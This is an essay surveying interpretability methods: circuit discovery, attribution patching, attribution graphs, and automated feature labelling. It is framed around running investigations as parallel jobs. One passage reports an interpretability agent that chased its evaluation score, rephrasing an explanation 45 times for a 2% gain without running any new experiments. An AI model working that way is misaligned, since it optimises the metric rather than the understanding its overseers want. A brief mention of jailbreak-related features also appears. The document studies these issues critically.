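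Most of these follow-ups depend on the first graph but not on each other. Once the researchers suspected planning at the line break, they could specify the suppression, the injections and the test of other positions all at once. Only the interventions on "like" required a separate graph for that word first. The published investigation therefore needed about three steps in sequence, even though its first hypothesis failed.

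The measurement revealed the line-break features because it covered more than the hypothesis required. The graph also contained features at the end of the line that promoted "rabbit", as the improvisation account would predict. An instance told to check only the end of the line could have found those features and reported that the expected mechanism was present. Splitting an investigation into narrow jobs risks this kind of mistake, and a better handover would not help, because nobody would have seen the line-break features to report them. A laboratory can reduce the risk by asking some instances to take broad measurements without a hypothesis.

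Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one or two hours, though validation can take longer. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also think that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step. Testing every possibility can reveal some details, such as the layer or word where a calculation happens, but they expect many others to be hard to guess.

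Once the planning hypothesis existed, other researchers could test it in many models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, examined models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the plan?* describes simpler methods than attribution graphs and finds that steering can change the rhyme in many models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires a plan to influence both the target word and the words leading up to it. It finds that models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore does not fully generalize to other models, and the original researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they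 studied. These later studies are still encouraging for splitting investigations into independent jobs, because testing a known hypothesis in one model needs no result from another.

### Exploring before there is a hypothesis

Neel Nanda (2025), who has supervised more than 20 papers, describes how interpretability researchers arrive at a hypothesis in *How I Think About My Research Process*. Nanda divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses to understand it, and distilling the findings into a few claims with evidence strong enough to convince a sceptic.

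According to Nanda, researchers in the exploration stage often don't yet know the right questions to ask. A project might begin with "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?", or just a feeling that something about chat models must be interesting. He advises running many experiments, plotting the data in different ways and moving fast. He thinks junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. Finding the right kind of question is often most of the work, and turning it into a precise hypothesis is then easy.

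Nanda's advice on exploration seems to support arguments both for and against splitting an investigation. Many exploratory experiments come from a standard toolkit, need no prior hypothesis and don't depend on one another, so a laboratory could give them to separate instances and collect a large batch of results. But Nanda also expects exploration to give the researcher an intuition for the subject, which later helps in designing experiments and recognising which anomalies are worth pursuing. If fifty instances each see one plot, none of them develops that intuition, so someone, or some later instance, has to look at all fifty plots together. Nanda recommends keeping a document of the most interesting results to make connections easier to spot. That document could also serve as a handover, though it would contain only what seemed interesting at the time.

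Researchers also return to earlier stages. When testing a hypothesis, they often have to go back to exploration because the hypothesis was badly posed or a result made no sense. When writing up the work, they find missing experiments and may have to go back to either of those stages. An investigation with four stages could therefore have far more than four dependent steps. Nanda presents all this as a personal model that may not generalise, and he gives no figures for how often researchers go back.

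### The finished circuit reopened

Researchers who later re-examined the 87% faithfulness figure for the Mary-and-John circuit found that it depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had removed the rest of the network. They had removed whole heads outside the circuit, which left intact some connections between the remaining heads that the proposed circuit did not include. When the later researchers removed connections instead, the circuit produced on average almost 150% of the full model's score difference. A figure above 100% means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not an improvement on 100%.

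The average also hid large differences between prompts. The original figure is the circuit's average score difference divided by the model's. The later researchers calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which can give a very different answer. Suppose the model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the original method gives 100%. The per-prompt percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, some prompts gave more than 10,000%, which can happen when the model's score difference is close to zero.

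The number of sentences used to calculate the replacement activity also affected the score. The later researchers reproduced the 87% with a sample of only about four sentences, and larger samples gave higher scores. They concluded that there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts, because the method of removal partly defines the task. Setting outputs to zero also removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between names.

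Other researchers have re-examined how well GPT-2 small does the task. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports testing the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one form of the original templates. The model failed for a substantial fraction of the names, including "Lisa". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%. This does not necessarily contradict the original 99.3%, which measures only how often the model scores the right name above the wrong one, even if it scores another word above both.

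Checks like these are easy to run in parallel. Once the circuit exists, a laboratory can list the templates, the names and the ways of removing components, and give each combination to a different instance. Doing this before publication would have shown how sensitive the 87% was and added at most one round. Deciding what to do about the disagreement is harder, because the researcher has to choose which version of the task the circuit should explain. If that choice changes which heads belong in the circuit, the earlier searches may need repeating.

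### What a published account leaves out

One objection to all these estimates is that scientists don't publish their work in the order they did it. Wang and colleagues write that starting at the output and working backwards was the easiest way to find the circuit, but they don't describe what else they tried. A depth of six might therefore be the depth of the published account, without the failed attempts.

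There is good evidence that the team was misled at least once. In an earlier version of the work, they knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary Mary-and-John sentences. Knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads then seemed to have little effect, although the proposed circuit relied on them. The averages removed the information about which name was repeated, but not the information that a name was repeated. The team switched to sentences with three different names, which removed that information too. The published paper presents this as a sensible choice of method, so a reader counting steps would not notice that a misleading result had led to it. The team also skipped some planned checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, so a fuller explanation would have taken more steps.

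The published order can also make the chain look longer than it is, as with the backup heads. So the objection shows only that a paper is poor evidence of the true depth, not that the depth was greater than six in every respect.

The table estimates the shortest chain of dependent steps for someone who already knows which experiments are useful. The original researchers needed a longer chain, because some of their steps led to changes of method or to nothing. If each published step had followed one failed attempt that the team needed to see before continuing, the depth would have been twelve. At the earlier illustrative rate of 95% per handover, going from six instances to twelve lowers the chance of success from about 77% to 57%. The conclusion about width still holds, because a search over a hundred heads can run as one batch however many times the team has to redo it.

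The choice of which cases to study and publish may matter more than any tidying of the write-up. The team chose the Mary-and-John task largely because it is crisp and resembles an algorithm, and they warned that it is probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. Lindsey and colleagues also present their successes. Investigations with long and confusing chains are more likely to run out of time and go unpublished, so six is probably too low an estimate for a typical behaviour in a larger model.

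Rerunning the Mary-and-John investigation with current AI agents and a complete log would reveal little about how many steps the discovery required, because the circuit is now so well known that an agent could skip the dead ends. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the circuit, it described the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads, and listed particular heads from memory. A fair measurement needs a behaviour that nobody has explained in print, and a record of every experiment, including the ones that failed.

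## Replacing a chain of experiments with a single batch

Wang and colleagues needed four searches in sequence to find the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, and they decided where to look next after each one. Later researchers wrote down the rule that such searches follow so that a program could apply it, and then found a way to estimate the results of all the searches at once.

### A program that follows the search

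Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues observed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that most circuit researchers set up a task, then repeatedly patched the model to remove the connections that made no difference. The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the patching.

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds directly into the other. The algorithm starts with the complete graph and proceeds as follows:

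1. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, pick an incoming edge and remove it temporarily, by replacing the activity it carries with the activity from a counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how far the reduced graph's output probabilities now are from the full model's.
4. If removing the edge increased that distance by less than a threshold τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
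5. Move to the next edge, and stop when none is left to test.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the reduced graph's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

In one test, the team ran ACDC on a behaviour that other researchers had already traced by hand. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the Mary-and-John task, one run took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and returned nine heads, all among the 26 already known.

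ACDC is still a chain of experiments, far longer than the human search. Each test uses the graph left by earlier removals, so its result can depend on every previous decision. The chain is tens of thousands of tests long, but this matters little because nobody has to think between tests. The order of the tests can also affect the circuit it finds. On one task, the team got better circuits by testing the heads within each layer in ascending order.

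ACDC's results also depend heavily on settings that people choose. At the threshold that returned nine heads, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. A threshold low enough to include them kept 443 edges and brought in heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. The team also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it removed edges by setting their activity to zero, but did poorly when it substituted counterfactual activity. On a task about completing Python documentation, setting activity to zero gave much worse circuits than substitution did. A researcher studying an unexplained behaviour would not know which setting to trust.

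### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the chain with a calculation. Suppose an edge carries activity e on the original prompt and e′ on the counterfactual, and m is the measure of success, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The effect of patching that edge is approximately

(e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e,

where the gradient ∂m/∂e gives the rate at which m changes as each number in e changes. Running the model forward on each prompt supplies e and e′ for every edge. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies all the gradients. The whole graph therefore takes three passes, however many edges it has.

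Suppose an edge carries the two numbers (2, 1) on the original sentence and (0, 3) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.7, −0.1). The numbers change by −2 and 2, so the estimated effect of patching is −2 × 0.7 + 2 × (−0.1) = −1.6. If the score difference was 3, its estimated value after patching is 1.4.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ranked every edge by the size of this estimate and kept the highest. The method separated circuit edges from the rest better than ACDC did on two of three tasks with hand-traced circuits. Poor individual estimates can evidently still rank the edges usefully. In the small model for the Python task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

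The method can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero for the unaltered network, so every gradient there is zero too. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures instead. They also found that running ACDC on the edges kept after the ranking worked better than the ranking alone, and they recommended this combination, which resembles two-round group testing.

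Patching every activation exactly, instead of estimating the effects, is hardly feasible in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each activation needs its own run of the model. All of those runs could in principle happen at once, but no laboratory would pay for them to study one prompt.

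### What the estimate misses

An estimate that is too high does little harm, since ordinary patching of the top candidates will expose the error. An estimate that is wrongly near zero is worse, because nobody will check that component. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

The first is saturation. Suppose a head's attention weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s measures how well the query matches the key, and the score difference is three times this weight. Switching from the original sentence to the counterfactual lowers s from 6 to 0 and the weight from 0.998 to 0.5, so patching would lower the score difference by 1.49, or about half. But the score difference barely changes with s near s = 6, where its gradient is only 0.0074. The estimated change is therefore −6 × 0.0074, or about −0.04, which would make the head look irrelevant.

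Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weight exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the right answer, −0.498 × 3 ≈ −1.49. For a whole model, the extra calculation takes less compute than two forward passes. Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the original and the counterfactual. With six evenly spaced points between s = 6 and s = 0, the estimate in the example is also −1.49. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version of edge attribution that integrates gradients in this way to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

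The second cause is cancellation, where a component raises the score directly but lowers it through a later layer. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −1.98 shrinks the total to 0.02, a tenth of its true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the sizes of the estimates. This enlarges the batch but doesn't lengthen the chain, because the repeats don't depend on each other.

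Backed-up components are harder to find, because exact patching misses them too. Conmy and colleagues built a miniature transformer whose output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y come from two heads. When both are 1, the output is 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The gradient for each head is therefore zero, as is the effect of patching each head alone. A gradient-based method that the team tested found neither head. ACDC removed the first head without any loss, which made the second essential, so it found only the second. Testing in sequence thus identified a head that no batch of single-component tests could have identified, although it missed the other.

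Kramár and colleagues also suggest a check for components the ranking missed. After patching the top candidates individually, the researcher patches the remaining components in random subsets. If no subset has much effect, this puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. A subset that happened to contain both members of a backed-up pair would also reveal that pair.

### Attribution graphs

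In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute a graph whose nodes are features instead of heads and layers. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but a laboratory does it once per model and can then use the transcoder on any prompt.

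For a given prompt, the method records the active features and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output. The corrections matter, since the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model reproduced its most likely next token only about half the time without them. The method then freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. Once these are fixed, the input to every feature is a simple sum. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

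A = a · w,

where a is the activity of s and w is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to t. If a "Digital" feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words starting with D, that edge contributes 2. If two other edges contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total input is 3.

These weights are exact for the frozen replacement model, whereas attribution patching only approximates the effect of a patch on the real model. But the replacement model is itself an approximation, and it can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the real model's. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely supports the method but raises the possibility that different kinds of transcoder divide the same mechanism differently.

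The program computes and prunes the graph without anyone having to make a decision. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which a person has to make sense of.

The first job is to group features. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital". They differed in the contexts and capitalisation they responded to, but only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated them as one. The right grouping depends on what the prompt is about. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

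The researcher then forms a hypothesis and tests it by changing a group of features in the real model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one group represented a number ending in 6. Reversing that group's activity made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the activity of the group for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. A simple interpretation of a graph can therefore fail to predict the result of one intervention even if it correctly predicts another.

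As the previous section described, reading a graph usually takes an hour or two and often yields little. More reading also can't reveal why a head attended to a particular position, because the method freezes the attention patterns and shows only what information the head moved. In the Mary-and-John investigation, researchers got from the name movers to the S-inhibition heads by asking that question, so an attribution graph would leave out the second link in the chain.

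### Automating the reading

Language models now do much of the grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five passages that activate it strongly and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and made a final pass to merge or drop groups. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features cost about five cents to annotate, and one with around 585 features cost about 60 cents.

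The team compared the automatic groups with 15 graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B that people had grouped by hand. A language model read the description of a group and tried to pick which five of ten passages activated the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time for the human groups and between 82% and 84% for the automatic ones, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the automatic groups are just as recognisable as the human ones, but not that they describe the mechanism correctly.

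A second test examined the mechanism more directly. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out "Texas" and then its capital. On 100 questions of this kind, the pipeline found a group for the unstated middle step in 97. In two of the other three, it overlooked the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. But the researchers knew in advance what the middle step should be. On arithmetic, where the known structure is more intricate, the group labels were too coarse to capture it. The pipeline also ignores each feature's location and which other features it influences, though people use both when they read a graph.

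Patel and colleagues also tried exploring without a hypothesis. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was, and read the ten that passed the filter. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water. The model may already have been preparing to name a river, which an intervention could test. At five cents each, grouping the 1,000 graphs would cost about $50, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. Since the team read only ten graphs, nobody knows how many interesting ones the filter rejected.

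Two other systems use more causal evidence. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group features by what drives them and what they affect, then have a language model write and score explanations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their system found groups responsible for a jailbreak that produced harmful advice, and steering those groups changed the behaviour. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group features by their responses to a few short prompts about each concept. They checked the labels with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the labelled groups did better than random groups and groups of similar influence. Validation can evidently run as a large batch too, as long as the hypotheses all have the same form. A program can write tests for whether a group represents Texas or any other US state, but not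 for a kind of mechanism that nobody has described yet.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Comparing localisation methods requires a score. Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark (2025) uses two measures, which Khan and colleagues describe as derived from the circuit's faithfulness to the full model, so researchers can use them without knowing the true circuit. Other benchmarks, such as InterpBench, use transformers built around a known circuit. This lets researchers check a method's result directly, but those models perform only small algorithmic tasks.

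A method can score well and still give the wrong circuit, as recent work on weight-sparse transformers shows. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them for narrow tasks and got small circuits that people could read. A researcher who replicated the work in 2026 confirmed most of this, finding smaller circuits than in an ordinary transformer on two of three tasks and for some of the sparse models on the third. These circuits looked interpretable, and the researcher then checked whether the original model worked the same way as the circuits.

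One check used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes for a similar result. The only attention head in that ordinary circuit spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit.

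Another check used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The researcher pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached a good score, but many of those produced circuits that used the second name instead and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

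These results count against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. The procedure searches directly for the smallest set of nodes that performs the task, so it favours combinations that happen to produce the right output. Methods that rank edges by their estimated effects, or prune attribution graphs by influence, don't optimise directly for performance and may well be more faithful, but this needs testing. A laboratory that wants to run localisation as a batch can run the checks as a batch too. The checks using different starting points, nonsense tasks and unfamiliar sentences don't depend on each other, and any of them would have exposed the problem.

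### How much of the chain is left

In the Mary-and-John investigation, a laboratory could now replace the four searches for heads with one estimate of every edge, then check the strongest candidates with a round of ordinary patching. In the same round, it could repeat the estimate with the name movers disabled to find the backup heads. This approach will miss some components, mostly those that are saturated, cancelled or backed up. Patching random subsets limits how much could have been missed, but doesn't identify the missing components.

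The test that separated the position signal from the name signal is harder to include in a single batch, because Wang and colleagues designed it after seeing what the S-inhibition heads do. Each extra pair of prompts needs only three passes, so a laboratory could prepare hundreds beforehand. Conmy and colleagues suggest automating the choice of counterfactual prompts as future work. But the batch would reveal the two signals only if a person or program had included prompts that vary position and name separately.

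With every edge already known, the researchers could also have traced the source of the position signal in the same round as the six datasets. The longest chain would have about four steps instead of six: the estimate, the checks, the experiments on the two signals, and the test of the whole circuit. The third premise, that a batch cannot replace these chains at an acceptable cost, is therefore largely false for localisation. It still holds for much of the explanation, because researchers cannot run the experiments on the two signals until they suspect that there are two.

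## Explaining individual features as many separate jobs

Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder should be the easiest interpretability work to split into short independent jobs. Researchers could explain the S-inhibition heads only after finding out which other heads they influenced. Labelling a feature starts from the simpler question of what that feature responds to, and doesn't require the labels of other features. If one layer has 16,384 features, a common size, a laboratory can write a job description for each in advance and run all the jobs at once.

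### One label from a fixed set of examples

Most feature labels come from a one-shot explainer. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 from the passages that activated them most. Bills and colleagues listed each token next to a number for its activation. The research group EleutherAI instead marks the most active words within each passage. In one of its examples, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a language model might infer from these that the feature responds to idioms.

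EleutherAI's library for this work, Delphi, is now a standard baseline. After the model has written an explanation, Delphi tests how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity. In the detection test, the scoring model reads the explanation and a mix of activating and non-activating passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it reads passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Guessing gives about 50% on either test. Researchers often add an embedding score, which needs no scoring model. It turns the explanation and the passages into vectors and measures how often an activating passage lies closer to the explanation than a non-activating one.

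Before the jobs can start, somebody has to run the network over a large body of text to find the activating passages, but one run serves every feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting passages by inserting a feature's direction into a language model and training the model's later layers to describe it in words. The paper reports that the trained model can also explain features it did not see in training.

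### Where one-shot labels fall short

In the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in one or two sentences, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed.

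Seven of the 19 labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature when the feature's effect on the next token would have explained it better. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where 14 were enough. Only two were wrong about the pattern. In one of these, Delphi described the feature as detecting "short substrings", but it responds to tokens ending in "u". The 38% therefore depends heavily on how strict the standard for a label is.

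Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an interpretability agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent could look at examples that activated a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, write its own test sentences, steer the network and score a draft explanation. When one feature seemed to respond to "video", the agent tried sentences about music videos, got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to recorded evidence. It also correctly found that a feature Delphi had attributed to the word "on" responds to nouns related to television.

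These improvements did not raise the agent's average score above Delphi's. The researchers also asked human experts to explain the same features with similar tools, and the experts scored much lower. The table gives the average scores for the 27 features that the agent, Delphi and the experts all explained.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
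| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Delphi and the agent each had the best explanation for 13 features, and the experts for one.

### Reasons to doubt the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne doubt the score because the experts wrote their explanations to meet the five criteria and still scored badly. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clean pattern, but the researchers found that the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An explanation that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications, which the scoring model seems to have trouble applying.

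The embedding scores support this interpretation. The experts came within two percentage points of Delphi on that test, the only one that doesn't require a language model to apply the explanation as a rule, and fell far behind on the other two. However, the evidence that the experts' explanations were better comes mainly from criteria that the researchers chose themselves. An explanation that doesn't help its reader predict the feature is flawed, even if everything in it is true. A stronger scoring model than Haiku 4.5 might have handled the qualifications, and this would be easy to check.

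The researchers also say the features themselves may limit the scores. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for those where no token accounted for as much as a tenth. They call the experts' low scores only weak evidence for such a ceiling, and 27 features are too few to show whether one exists.

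Giving the agent access to the score changed how it worked. On one feature, it spent five rounds testing four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. It rarely used its steering tool, because learning about a feature's effect on the output did not raise the score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Such a script can run all its strategies at once, so a laboratory that judges explanations by this score has little reason to run a chain of experiments.

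### Agents that improve with more rounds

Other researchers report that iteration helps. Han and colleagues describe an early example, MAIA, a 2024 agent for computer-vision models. It used a vision-language model to design experiments, generate test images and revise its explanation based on the results.

Han and colleagues' own system, SAGE, does something similar for text. It starts with four hypotheses about a feature, writes sentences that should activate it under each one, and accepts, rejects or refines the hypotheses based on measured activity. A final review can trigger more tests up to three times. The team tested SAGE on ten features from each of four layers in three models, against a baseline of one-shot explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

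The size of the improvement depended on what the team measured. When a language model wrote new sentences from the explanation alone, the share that strongly activated the feature rose from 30% to 59%, averaged over the twelve layers. When a language model used the explanation to predict activity on existing text, the correlation with the real activity rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. This difference may explain much of the disagreement with the SPAR study, whose scores all use existing text. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature was negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". The broader label would do reasonably well on existing text if most of the contractions in the sample were "can't", but a model writing new sentences from it would often choose a contraction that doesn't activate the feature. However,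 the first measure favours SAGE, which also spends its rounds writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports a smaller improvement on prediction, and only for features that are hard to interpret. In its tests, agents that refined their explanations predicted these features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods did. One feature that had looked meaningless to the researchers turned out to respond to parallels between concepts.

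The evidence from InterpAgent is weaker than it first appears. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) start with a one-shot explanation and revise it up to four times. For each explanation, their agent writes twelve sentences that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, then ranks all the explanations on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4.

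But there were four revisions and only one original, so if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than chance would predict. A fairer baseline would be the best of five one-shot explanations written independently, which a laboratory could produce in parallel. The agent did improve some explanations. For example, it changed one label from "expressions of knowledge about technology" to "informal French", and its test sentences supported the change.

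DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence for iteration. It writes three descriptions of each feature, covering what activates it, which output tokens it promotes, and how the two are related. It tests all three, revises any that fail, and stops after at most ten rounds.

The input score combines the share a of matching sentences that activate the feature with the share b of similar but non-matching sentences that do not:

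input score = 2ab / (a + b).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.64 rather than the ordinary average of 0.70, which penalises an overly broad description for its poor boundary. The output score rewards a description for covering promoted tokens and penalises it for covering suppressed ones. Suppose steering a feature raises the score of the token "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" gets (3 + 2)/5 = 1. A broader description that also covers "fierce" gets (3 + 2 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

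On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. But DAFI's first drafts had already scored 82.1%, so iteration accounts for only 9.3 points of the 13.1-point gap. The output score improved more. DAFI scored 66.7% on output, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a one-pass method. On a set of 250 features, DAFI's output score rose from 32.5% in the first draft to 69.5%, and the share of features that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%.

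Like the SPAR agent, DAFI refines its explanations using the same scores that the researchers report, and keeps the best-scoring version. The output descriptions and their scores also come from the same record of token changes. Liu and colleagues partly address these overlaps by asking a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge the results again. It agreed with 87% of the original pass decisions on the output side. Two human researchers who checked a sample of 40 features agreed with at least 92% of the pass decisions about the relation between input and output.

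### Features with no clear pattern

More rounds cannot help if a feature has no pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) examines why some explanations are bad, using 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Its system shows an expert the passages that activate a feature, alongside explanations from three language models. The expert decides whether the explanations are adequate and, if not, whether they missed a pattern or the feature has none. Three experts each gave final verdicts on 85 to 106 features, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

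All three experts attributed most failures to the autoencoder. In the final totals, 45% to 51% of features had adequate explanations, and 84% to 89% of the rest responded to a mixture of passages with no common pattern. These totals are rough because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers prepared. But among the features that the experts inspected themselves, noisy activity also accounted for more failures (61) than patterns that the explanations had missed (20).

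Automatic scores did not expose these failures. A rule based only on scores correctly identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained. The individual experts, with help from the classifier, identified between 67% and 87%. However, some features may look noisy only because the experts examined inputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best described by their output may need their own category.

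### Labels that depend on other features

Two feature labels can each be accurate but mislead when read together. An autoencoder sometimes splits one concept across several features, which researchers call feature splitting. This is useful if the parts are meaningful, such as separate features for algebra and geometry. In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead.

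One of the DECODE experts found a feature that responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The feature apparently did not respond to "state", but a second feature responded only to it. An instance that saw only the second feature could correctly report that it detects "state", but would have no evidence that the first feature misses that word. Someone relying on the first feature to find every word starting with "sta" would miss one of the most common.

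Some instances could compare features while others are still labelling them, because the dictionary of directions is available from the start. Two features that divide a concept often have similar directions, so a program can pick out the most similar pairs from the about 134 million possible among 16,384 features, and a laboratory can give each of those pairs to a separate instance. Each comparison is a larger job than labelling one feature, because the instance must see the evidence for both features.

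The DECODE experts put between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features in arbitrarily divided pairs. This is probably an undercount, because they considered only pairs above a similarity threshold, and each expert's results included fewer than half of the divided features in the reference set.

Features best described by their effect on the output also need more than a list of activating passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they examined in this group. A human expert described one of them as anticipating a next token related to applications, and that description scored 55% on detection. Delphi's description covered only the input patterns and scored 85.5%.

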